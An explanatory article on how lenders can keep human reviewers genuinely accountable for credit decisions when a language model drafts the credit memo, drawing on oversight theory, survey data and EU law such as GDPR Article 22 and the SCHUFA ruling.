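# Human ownership of credit decisions when AI drafts the rationale

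## How is a credit decision made, and what does the AI draft?

A credit decision is a lender's choice to grant a loan, refuse it, or offer it on other terms. The loan portfolio is often a bank's largest asset, its main source of revenue and a primary source of financial risk, according to *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), a handbook for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. Because so much is at stake, lenders document their decisions extensively. In business lending, the main document is the credit memo, which sets out the borrower's finances, the risks, a recommendation and the reasons for it, known as the rationale.

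Until a few years ago, people wrote the whole memo. Some lenders now use a language model, an AI system that generates text, to read the borrower's file, draft the memo and often recommend an outcome. The reviewer is the person with authority to decide the application after seeing the draft, such as an underwriter or loan officer. The reviewer accepts the AI's recommendation or departs from it, and is accountable for the result either way. An outsider learns very little from a signature under a well-written memo, because the reviewer may have judged the loan or may only have seen that the memo looked complete.

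### One application, from intake to notice

A hypothetical bakery asks its bank for $400,000 to buy equipment. The loan officer first collects tax returns, annual accounts, bank statements, a list of existing debts, and papers on any collateral and guarantors. Under US safety-and-soundness standards, which the OCC reprints for its examiners, the file should identify the loan's purpose and the source of repayment, and enable the bank to make an informed decision.

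An analyst then turns the documents into figures. For a loan like this one, a key figure is the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash a business has available for debt payments in a year divided by the debt payments due that year. The bakery's cash flow is 120,000 dollars a year, and its debt payments, including the new loan, would be 90,000 dollars, so its ratio would be 1.33.

The next step is to check the loan against this bank's lending policy, which requires coverage of at least 1.25. The loan's coverage of 1.33 meets that requirement. Policies also allow exceptions, which someone has to justify and approve. According to the OCC, a large number of exceptions can mean that the bank is taking on more risk than it wants or that its policy is too strict, while having none can mean that the policy is too vague for a loan to violate.

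Banks have begun to try language models for the tedious work of checking long loan files against lending policy. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype for corporate loans at Erste Bank. The system extracts rules from the bank's lending policies, compares the application documents with those rules, and flags exceptions, missing information and possible violations. The check still depends on the figures in the file, so software that compares the bakery's 1.33 with the minimum of 1.25 will pass the bakery however the 1.33 was calculated.

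An AI system then drafts the bakery's memo. The draft gives the coverage ratio as 1.33 against a minimum of 1.25 and recommends approval. This is wrong because the 120,000 in cash flow includes a one-off insurance payment of 20,000, which the draft treats as recurring income. Without it, cash flow is 100,000, the ratio is 100,000 / 90,000, or 1.11, and the application falls short of policy. The bakery did receive the payment, so a reviewer will find the mistake only by asking what the 120,000 consists of.

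The memo goes to a person or group with delegated authority, meaning that the bank has empowered them to approve loans up to some limit of size or risk. A single officer can decide quickly and is plainly accountable, but the bank then depends on that officer's knowledge and ethics. A committee pools its members' knowledge, but the OCC warns that it can also diminish accountability and slow the bank down. Many banks send larger or riskier loans to more senior approvers. The OCC doesn't recommend any of these approaches over the others. Its examiners check whether the documentation and analysis were sufficient for an informed decision and whether the approver had the authority to make it. An AI draft makes the OCC's concern about committee accountability more pressing, because five members may all read the same draft, each assuming that another has checked the accounts.

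Finally, the bank tells the applicant its decision. In the United States, a declined applicant receives an adverse-action notice, which gives the main reasons for the refusal or explains how to obtain them. A shortened version of a rationale written for colleagues can therefore reach the applicant, and the law sets requirements for both the reviewer and the letter.

Consumer loans go through much the same stages faster. Retail portfolios, as the OCC notes, consist of large groups of similar loans that suit automated analysis, while commercial loans differ more from one another and a single one can be big enough to hurt the bank. Memos are drafted mainly for business credit. A credit card application may not need one, and its rationale may be a short list of reasons.

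### A score and a draft

Lenders used statistical models long before language models existed, and they still rely heavily on them. A credit scoring model takes a fixed set of inputs, such as income, existing debts and past repayment, and produces a number that estimates how likely the borrower is to default. The same inputs give the same score, and after a few years the lender can check the scores against which borrowers defaulted.

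A language model generates text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the instructions, the documents and the words so far. It can write a fluent case for a loan without estimating the probability of default, and two runs on the same file may produce different memos. *AI That’s Credit Smart, Maximizes Edge whilst Minimizing Risks (Part II)* (Cheong, Singh and Nagarajan, 2026) warns that general-purpose chatbots may mix facts with plausible fabrications or omit critical context, even when told which sources to use. All three writers work for S&P Global Market Intelligence, and the warning introduces the company's product, Credit Memo Builder.

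Cheong and colleagues describe how the product works. An analyst types instructions and can upload confidential documents. A coordinating program determines what information the memo needs and retrieves it from approved sources, including company financials, earnings transcripts, news and ratings research. The system reviews this material, drafts the sections and runs validation checks. The finished memo cites a source for each claim and summarizes the steps behind each section. Cheong and colleagues give no error rates, so a lender has to either trust that these safeguards work or measure their effect.

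Citations should help against invented figures. They would do little in the bakery's case, because the 120,000 does appear on the page of accounts that the citation links to. A citation also can't show whether the drafted reasons are the ones that produced the recommendation.

Some parts of a memo suit a language model better than others. S&P Global's *Credit Memo Automation* (July 2025) calls the memo a natural candidate for generative AI because it has a strict structure and plenty of source material, but advises against using AI for all of it, since spreadsheet templates may handle financial tables and projections better. The company wrote that models were excellent at summarising, and at attributing a financial trend to a cause when the connection was already in the sources, but that explanations a model came up with itself were "not yet fully reliable". Models have improved a good deal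 since then, but the distinction still matters because a reviewer can check a copied figure in seconds and may need an hour to check an explanation.

A single document often contains both a credit score and AI-drafted prose. Credit Memo Builder, for instance, can draw on numerical credit scores for companies that have no agency rating. A reviewer then has to check which inputs went into the score and how well the model has predicted defaults, and separately whether the written argument holds and what it leaves out.

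### Hard and soft information

Credit scores and financial statements are hard information, meaning that anyone who opens the file sees the same figures. Soft information is knowledge about a borrower that is difficult to put into numbers, such as the explanation for a lawsuit or an officer's sense of how the owner behaves in a bad season, formed over ten years of dealing with them. Supervisors expect lenders to weigh some soft information. The standards in the OCC's handbook list the borrower's "character and willingness to repay" alongside finances and collateral.

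HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, interviewed German bank staff for *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025). One customer adviser recalled parents on parental leave, to whom the adviser would never have expected the bank to offer a mortgage. A caseworker found their situation understandable and told the adviser to process the application manually. The drop in income was hard information, but a person had to notice that its cause was ordinary and temporary and count that in the applicants' favour.

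Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco suspect that AI tilts lending towards borrowers whom hard data describe well. Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending*, found that US banks that use AI more intensively tend to hold a smaller share of small-business loans, which rely more on personal and business relationships. These banks also tend to have higher returns on assets and higher shares of problem loans. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured AI use indirectly. As Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Bank AI use was linked to a smaller share of small-business lending*, they inferred it from the skills banks sought in online job advertisements, and a bank that hires AI specialists may put them to work on fraud or marketing. Nordqvist treats the result as an early association, not as evidence that AI causes banks to turn particular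 firms away.

A conventional score has no place for a loan officer's note about a phone call, but a language model can read the note and include it in the memo. The AI can therefore use soft information once somebody writes it down, though people never write down much of it. In the bakery's case, the 20,000 is hard information, a line on a bank statement, but the owner and anyone who thought to ask may be the only people who know it will not recur.

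### Who proposes and who decides

Lenders combine people and AI in three main arrangements, and which one a bank uses determines what there is for a reviewer to own.

In some lending, the AI decides and people see only the exceptions. The OCC describes four possible results in automated retail lending: auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. Most decisions on unsecured consumer loans are automatic, because the criteria are mainly past credit performance and some standards for income and loan amount. The OCC adds that many bank managers prefer to decide as many applications as possible this way, for reasons of cost and efficiency. German banks often use a traffic-light system, in which green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst for the final decision. Such systems do not necessarily use AI in the modern sense. HIIG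 found that rigid if-then rules still predominate, and that some employees did not know whether their system used rules or AI.

In Japan, Shizuoka Bank and its partner MRI put an AI credit assessment service for unsecured loans into use on 18 May 2026, according to Payment Navi's *Providing an “AI Credit Assessment Service” for Shizuoka Bank’s Unsecured Loan Underwriting*. The service relies on a model that learns to make the approve-or-reject decisions that credit analysts made before.

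In other lending, the AI recommends and a person decides. Retail applications marked "recommended approve" or "recommended decline" generally go to a member of staff for manual underwriting. The bakery's draft also goes to a reviewer, but it includes several pages of argument along with the recommendation. This arrangement makes it hardest to tell whether the decision is the reviewer's own, because the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation before opening the file.

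In the third arrangement, the AI assembles the evidence and writes a draft without a recommendation. It would lay out the bakery's cash flow item by item, show the policy minimum, and list the risks and open questions. The reviewer would have to write the recommendation. How much this changes in practice depends on the draft, since the selection of facts can strongly favour one outcome without stating it. A bank may well use all three arrangements, for example one for credit cards, another for small-business loans and another for large corporate loans.

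### How far drafting has spread by 2026

The most direct figures on memo drafting come from S&P Global, which sells a drafting tool. *Leveraging AI for Efficient Credit Memo Preparation* (2026) reports the company's email survey of senior credit risk professionals at 39 firms, conducted in April and May 2026. The sample mixed banks with asset managers, insurers and other corporations. Of these firms, 41% described their memo process as very manual, with tools such as Word and Excel. A third (about thirteen firms) combined AI with manual work, 13% had built their own systems, and 5% (two firms) used AI-enabled tools such as Microsoft Copilot or third-party systems. The published results do not show whether the AI drafted the rationale at the firms that combined it with manual work, or did something else, such as summarising the news.

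For comparison, *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* covers 44 institutions that McKinsey surveyed and interviewed in the second half of 2024. Memo drafting was among the most piloted uses of generative AI, but full deployment of any use was rare, and no bank had fully deployed a system that synthesised information for credit decisions. The two samples differ too much to estimate a growth rate from them.

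Reported adoption is higher in surveys that cover more kinds of AI or more uses. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of responding financial firms were piloting or using AI of any kind, including scoring models, in credit risk and underwriting. Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI* reports on a Bank of Japan survey of 150 institutions. About 80% already used generative AI, and more than 90% used or were trialling it, but these figures cover any purpose, not lending in particular.

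SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software, sponsored a mid-2026 survey in which FT Longitude questioned 300 bank executives from 31 countries. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* reports that only 10% said their banks already used AI for autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale, while 76% expected this within five years. Only 18% said their banks had fully operational, embedded governance processes for AI models. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes a similar gap in business lending, where banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

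A project at Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG) in Japan has gone further than most pilots. In May 2025 the bank signed a 5 billion yen deal with the start-up Sakana AI to automate banking documents, including credit approval memos, The Japan Times reported. By March 2026, according to Japan FinTech Observer's *Beyond Document Generation* (2026), a six-month trial had ended, the system was moving to real-world testing, and the bank was preparing a phased rollout across its branches. The developers say the system handles initial data analysis, financial simulations and the drafting of the final approval documents. A document written to obtain approval tends to argue for it, so a tool that drafts one may in effect recommend approval even if nobody designed it to.

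The main appeal of AI drafting is that it saves time. ConnectOne Bank in New Jersey said an AI agent from the software firm nCino cut the time its staff spent on document-related tasks by 60% over three months (Lucy, 2026, *How ConnectOne Bank uses AI to save time on admin work*). S&P Global said in 2025, based on trials in its own laboratories, that AI could save up to 50% of an analyst's time on a complex memo. Both figures come from interested parties, and they cover the time spent producing documents but not the time a reviewer needs to check them. If a lender halves the drafting time and then expects each reviewer to sign twice as many memos, it changes the review as well as the drafting.

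### Four outcomes of a review

A draft is sound if a careful person with the whole file and the lender's policy would make the same recommendation, and wrong otherwise. The reviewer can accept the recommendation or override it by making a different final decision. Whether the loan is repaid is a poor guide to whether the draft was sound. The bakery might repay every dollar with coverage of 1.11, but the draft that counted the insurance money would still have been wrong at the time.

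| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is sound | Good recommendation stands | Needless override |
| Draft is wrong | Missed error | Caught error |

A reviewer can override the recommendation without refusing the loan. With 100,000 dollars of cash flow and a minimum ratio of 1.25, the bakery could carry debt payments of 80,000 a year, so a smaller loan or a longer term that cut the annual payments by 10,000 would meet the policy. The table also leaves out a case in which a reviewer may spot the insurance payment, put the ratio at 1.11, and approve the loan anyway as a documented exception. Because that outcome matches the recommendation, a lender that records only outcomes will miss that the reviewer caught the error.

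Two rates follow from the table. The detection rate is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer catches, and the needless override rate is the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer overturns. A lender needs both because a count of overrides doesn't show whether the reviewer overrode the right drafts. Suppose that 10 drafts in 100 are wrong and that two reviewers each override 15. The first overrides 6 of the 10 wrong drafts and 9 of the 90 sound ones, for a detection rate of 60% and a needless override rate of 10%. The second picks drafts at random and on average overrides 1.5 of the wrong ones and 13.5 of the sound ones, so both rates are 15%.

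A reviewer who rubber-stamps approves every draft without an examination that could have changed the outcome. Both rates are then zero, so 90 of the 100 final decisions are right. The careful reviewer gets 87 right (6 plus 81), assuming that every caught error leads to the right decision. The total is lower because the careful reviewer prevents 6 mistakes but introduces 9. Careful review is therefore better for the lender only if a missed error costs, on average, more than one and a half times as much as a needless override.

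## What makes a decision the reviewer's own?

Banks that use AI in lending usually promise to keep a "human in the loop", which means only that a person plays some part in what an automated system does. That part can be a signature, a veto, a review or a decision. A signature records that a named person accepts the memo. A veto is the power to stop a loan, which someone can hold without ever opening a file. Reviewing means checking the draft against the evidence. Deciding means weighing whether to lend, refuse or offer other terms, and then choosing one. An analyst may review a memo thoroughly but have no say in the outcome, and a director with a veto may then sign the memo because the analyst's initials are on it.

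The usual labels for human oversight don't help much in telling whether a decision is the reviewer's own. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) distinguishes a human in command, who has the final say over a system, from a human in the loop, who corrects its output as it works, and a human on the loop, who watches and steps in when something looks wrong. A reviewer who is in the loop by this definition may be deciding loans or only signing off on them.

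To own a decision, the reviewer has to not only take part in the process but also understand the grounds for the decision, be able to decide otherwise, have their own reasons and answer for the result.

### Six conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees an AI system effectively if they have power over its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the job. They say the first three are enough to make the person morally responsible. For credit decisions, dividing the list differently is useful, into information, competence, time, power to depart from the draft, reasons of one's own, and answerability, because a lender supplies each by different means.

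The reviewer needs information beyond the draft, though it need not be complete. A reviewer who receives the memo without the accounts can't discover that the bakery's cash flow includes an insurance payment. Knowledge of the tool also matters, because a reviewer who has seen it treat one-off receipts as regular income will look for them next time.

Competence is the ability to see what the information means. Suppose a draft correctly reports that one customer buys 70% of a plumbing firm's services. An experienced commercial lender asks what happens if that customer leaves, while a newcomer may read the sentence and move on. Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list because a competent person is roughly one who knows what to do and can do it, so the other conditions already cover it. That seems right philosophically, but a lender still has reason to list competence separately,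 because training a reviewer can take years, while giving them access to a file is quick.

A reviewer with sixty memos to clear in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. That may be enough for a consumer application with a few fields, but not for a business loan whose projections take an hour to check. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses a bank employee who decides on the basis of an AI credit assessment as its example of a partly automatic decision. It also repeats a warning that people may rubber-stamp such decisions because they lack time, context or skills.

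The reviewer must also be able to act on what they find. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) reports that heavy workloads and unclear guidelines made this harder, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no relevant difference a pseudo-option, and distinguish it from a real option that is merely unattractive. An override button that managers forbid staff to press is a pseudo-option. If pressing it requires twenty minutes of form-filling, the option is real, but reviewers will presumably use it less than they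 should.

Taking away real choice can also make people feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, each with six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI system left six, four, two or one of these available and greyed out the rest. In the last round every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt. Those with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could also reject all the actions, but they did so in under 2% of decisions, probably because rejection couldn't save the drone.

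The participants were laypeople in a simulation, and feeling responsible is not the same as being responsible. Still, a loan officer whose only practical option is to approve may well feel less responsible for the loan, even if the job description assigns that responsibility to the officer. The result also complicates the case for giving reviewers more freedom, since the group with one option made the most accurate choices in the earlier rounds, because the simulated AI never removed the correct option.

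A reviewer can adopt every reason in a draft as their own, provided they have tested those reasons and could say what would have changed their mind. If the owner of a haulage firm rings to ask why the bank wants a personal guarantee, and the loan officer can only read the memo aloud, the officer has not made the reasons their own. The reasons must also be about the loan. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 for recovering welfare overpayments, staff were supposed to validate the automated debt notices. According to the European Union paper, many processed them without proper review because internal targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy. Their reasons for processing the notices therefore concerned the targets rather than the debts.

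Answerability means that the reviewer expects to explain the decision and to bear some consequence if it was careless. Without it, a competent reviewer with the whole file and enough time can still approve a loan as a favor to a colleague and face no consequences. It is by far the cheapest condition to create, because a bank has to pay for time and training but can make a reviewer answerable with one line in a job description. However, it can backfire. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to file a report after each override may leave a wrong output alone if they doubt they can explain the change.

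### Tracking and tracing

The best-known attempt to turn conditions like these into a theory comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but had no detailed idea of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its answer on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds people responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the result is random, so they have adopted the coin as part of their process and can't blame it afterwards. A reviewer who knowingly signs drafts without reading them is in much the same position, unlike a victim of brainwashing.

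Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to arrangements of people and machines. Their tracking condition requires the whole arrangement to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that it would have behaved differently had these been different. They illustrate it with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was responding to the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A policy check that passes the bakery on its stated coverage ratio has the same defect.

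Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody intends any misuse. The same gap could easily arise at a bank if the team that tested the drafting tool knew that it mishandled one-off income but the loan officers who signed the memos didn't.

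The theory demands less of the individual reviewer than it first appears to. Tracking is a property of the whole arrangement, so with an accurate enough AI, the bank's lending could track the facts very well even if the reviewer contributed nothing. Tracing could lead to the head of credit risk instead of the reviewer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept such results because, in their view, control need not lie with the person closest to the outcome. A lender can therefore have meaningful human control over its lending even if no reviewer owns any of the decisions. Control also doesn't make a decision good, since a loan officer who turns down a sound applicant out of spite fully owns that refusal.

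### Four reviewers

A reviewer can sign a memo after forty seconds, happen to be right, and still own the decision. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when a worker hits the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot injures someone, and an underwriter who renews a small overdraft for a customer of fifteen years may need only forty seconds because they already know the customer. The reviewer's speed matters less than what they would have done with a faulty draft.

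Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and explain it with a tennis match. Rain stops a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal, and the channel shows their final from the previous year, which Federer won. A viewer who thinks the match is live sees Federer serving for the title, switches off and concludes that he has won. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer had good grounds for this true belief, but would have believed the same if Federer had lost. A reviewer who signs a sound memo, but would have signed a faulty one in the same forty seconds, is right in this way and has not decided anything about the loan.

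A second reviewer spends an hour with the accounts, recalculates the ratio, rings the borrower about an odd receipt and reaches the decision the draft recommended, as the first reviewer did. This was not rubber-stamping, because the examination could have changed the decision. Fischer and Ravizza also focus on how the actual process is disposed to respond, and it has that disposition even when nothing triggers it. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are examining the cases. The European Union paper cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers could have been attentive and the recommendations good, or the officers could have no longer checked them.

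A third reviewer concludes that the draft is wrong, but needs a manager's consent to override it. Banks have good reasons to require this consent. If the manager looks at the evidence and is sometimes persuaded, the reviewer has influence and the two share the decision. If the manager looks at the evidence and refuses, the decision is the manager's, and the file should record the manager's name and the reviewer's objection. The arrangement fails when the manager always refuses, so the reviewer gives up asking and signs approvals they don't believe in. That reviewer has no power over the recommendation, but could still decline to sign. How much blame they deserve depends partly on what would happen to them if they declined.

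The last reviewer studies the file alone, decides to refuse the loan and then has the AI write the reasons. The decision is plainly the reviewer's own, but the rationale may not be. Suppose the reviewer refused because the owner couldn't explain a fall in orders, and the AI, which has only the financial statements, writes that the firm has too much debt. That may be true, but it isn't why the reviewer refused the loan. If the reviewer had written down the reason in two lines before the AI started, they could have checked the AI's draft against it.

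Rewriting an AI's text is no substitute for making the decision, though it can feel like one. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) collects people's descriptions of AI-assisted work that they did or didn't feel they owned. One attorney said, "I rewrite all communication generated by AI so I own it," but gave a legal memorandum as the example of low ownership. A student judged ownership by how much of the text had been typed by hand. A clinical informatics specialist felt more ownership of a choice about which jobs to pursue, where AI had helped to spot patterns, than of a LinkedIn post. The specialist's instinct is the better guide for credit decisions, because a reviewer can rephrase every sentence of the bakery's memo without correcting the 1.33, while correcting that figure alone can change the outcome.

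### Answering for what one did not control

A lender that makes reviewers answerable but withholds the other conditions puts them in what *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

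One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they had inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The press blamed human error. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had mostly spent their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They responded wrongly and all 228 people on board died. The press focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish accepts that the operators in both cases made serious mistakes, but argues that they took the blame while the people who had designed and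 managed the systems were overlooked.

The analogy with lending is imperfect. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, and business loans tend to go bad slowly and in private. The article's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians escaped blame. A bank could take just as much care over a failed loan. But the file will still contain the reviewer's signature and may not show how long the queue was that day, so investigators will probably focus on the reviewer first.

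*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how "human-in-the-loop" arrangements shift liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim responsibility for downstream harms. In lending, the supplier of a drafting tool can blame the bank that approved its output, and the bank can blame the loan officer.

Whether it can ever be fair to make people answer for decisions they didn't control depends on what answering involves. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists gaps in responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish: there may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain why something happened, or nobody in a position to prevent harm. Blaming a reviewer who had eight minutes and half the file addresses only the first gap, and it blames the wrong person. That reviewer can't explain the decision and was badly placed to prevent it.

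Earlier choices can change this verdict. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because they chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to pilots, who should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do their duty. A reviewer who had a manageable queue and left it until Friday afternoon is responsible for the rushed signatures. If the bank set an impossible queue, whoever set it is responsible, although a reviewer who could see the problem had some duty to say so.

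*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) holds the human principal, the person in charge of an AI agent, strictly answerable whether or not anyone carried out the formal oversight procedures. It also concedes that a deployment will fail in practice if it demands this much of a person without support. It makes more sense to hold the lender strictly answerable than the loan officer, because the lender chose the system and can stop using it.

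The lender also wrote the credit policy, set the workload and made the override rules, and it remains responsible for them however carefully the reviewer works. The European Union paper argues that organisations should not treat human oversight as a safety net for a defective system, and that a failure should lead to a root-cause analysis. After the bakery's loan, the bank would have to ask why the reviewer missed the payment, why the draft gave cash flow as a single total, and whether anyone had tested the tool on one-off income.

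### Is individual ownership a fiction?

A stronger view is that the decision belongs entirely to the lender. A bank lends its own money under its own policy, and it wants two underwriters with the same file to reach the same answer, so it seems odd to call either answer the underwriter's own. On this view, individual ownership is a fiction that shields the bank from complaints by making a named employee answer for them.

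Green (2022), whom Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, reaches a similar position from evidence about government algorithms. Green argues that people are "unable to perform the desired oversight functions", so policies that require human oversight legitimize faulty algorithms without fixing them. Green proposes making institutional oversight the central mechanism instead. As Sterz and colleagues describe it, this includes gathering evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to do so.

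The objection is correct for much consumer lending. If a reviewer clears an unsecured loan in a minute under fixed rules, only the institution can plausibly own the decision. According to the European Union paper, a process is effectively automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Such a bank would do better to call the decision automated and take responsibility for it as an institution.

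The objection is much weaker where the policy does not determine the decision. No policy can settle in advance whether an owner's explanation for a lawsuit is believable, or whether parents on leave will return to their old income. Someone has to judge, and two competent people may judge differently without either making a mistake. The bank can make such a judgement only through an employee who has the facts and the authority. Green's doubts about what people can do are serious, but the lender can provide several of the conditions people need to make these judgements.

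The reviewer's responsibility can grow without reducing the bank's. Sterz and colleagues hold a reviewer and the organisation that deploys the system both responsible for a risk if both had the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with it. Sources disagree somewhat on whether responsibility can rest with an institution alone. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes tracing as leading to "a responsible human or institution", whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist on at least one person. The stricter version is safer for a bank, because it can easily have a report on its drafting tool's weaknesses that none of its loan officers has read.

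*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises the literature on oversight for usually focusing on the professional who operates the system and neglecting the person subject to the decision, who needs room to understand, question and reshape it. A loan officer's sense of ownership does not in itself help a declined applicant, who needs an employee able to consider new facts and reopen the file. That employee need not be the one who signed the decision.

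## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, consumers have rights when software refuses their loan application that they don't have when a person refuses it, so the law has to distinguish a reviewer who decides from one who only signs. The distinction matters less under US federal law, because no general federal rule appears to require a person to make credit decisions. The EU and UK rules mostly protect individuals, so they usually don't cover loans to companies.

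### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The main question in a dispute over a refused consumer loan is therefore likely to be whether the decision was based solely on automated processing.

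Under 2017 guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement must be meaningful to take a decision out of Article 22, so a reviewer who rubber-stamps every score is not enough (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a lender escape the article by having somebody click a button. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

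The authorities also read the article as a prohibition, so a lender can breach it even if no applicant objects. A lender may automate a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. Lenders would naturally rely on the contract exception, but a bank that already employs reviewers may struggle to show that automation was necessary. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. An automated decision can use sensitive data, such as health data, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

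The penalties can be large. In October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost EUR 825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for telling drivers too little about it, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. The case did not involve credit, but a lender's automated refusals come under the same article of the law.

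### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness for banks and other clients. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

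The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated, and it affected OQ significantly because the German court had found that banks refused consumers with insufficient scores a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

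The judges also wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank counted as making a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that, under the ruling, the same score can be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a threshold but not at a bank that treats the score as one factor among several. This is awkward for the scoring company, which has to know before it processes the data whether its score will be a decision, because its duties to inform people depend on this.

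### What this implies for a drafted recommendation

Lölfing and Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, conclude from the case that, in general, an act that only prepares the final decision can also count as a decision. An AI-drafted recommendation is a preparatory act. If a bank's reviewers refuse nearly every applicant the AI recommends refusing, the recommendation plays much the same role as OQ's score, and a court could treat it as the decision even though a person signed the memo.

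This extends the judgment beyond its facts, because SCHUFA sold a score to other companies, while a drafting tool produces text that the lender itself uses. There is also less of a gap in the applicant's protection, since the lender is responsible for both the draft and the decision and can't send the applicant elsewhere for an explanation. However, a scoring company usually can't find out how its clients use its scores, whereas a lender can find out how its own reviewers use the drafts and would find it hard to plead ignorance.

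The judges looked at what happened to people with bad scores, so a lender should look separately at the people whom the AI recommends refusing. Suppose a tool handles 1,000 consumer applications and recommends approving 800 and refusing 200. Reviewers overturn 80 of the approvals and 4 of the refusals. They therefore refuse 196 of the 200 people whom the tool recommended refusing, or 98%, which fits the description "in almost all cases". Their agreement rate across all applications is lower, at about 92% (916 cases), which may look like active review.

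As with the Spanish police officers, the 98% figure does not prove that the reviewers did nothing. The SCHUFA judgment is of little help here, because a bank that applies a cut-off mechanically and a bank with an excellent tool and careful staff can produce the same figure. The second bank would want evidence of what its reviewers do when a recommendation is wrong.

A newer law makes the argument over "solely" less important for many consumer loans. Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person also took part. They can ask for an explanation, give their point of view and request a review of the decision. The directive does not cover mortgages, and it requires national laws to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

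### The AI Act

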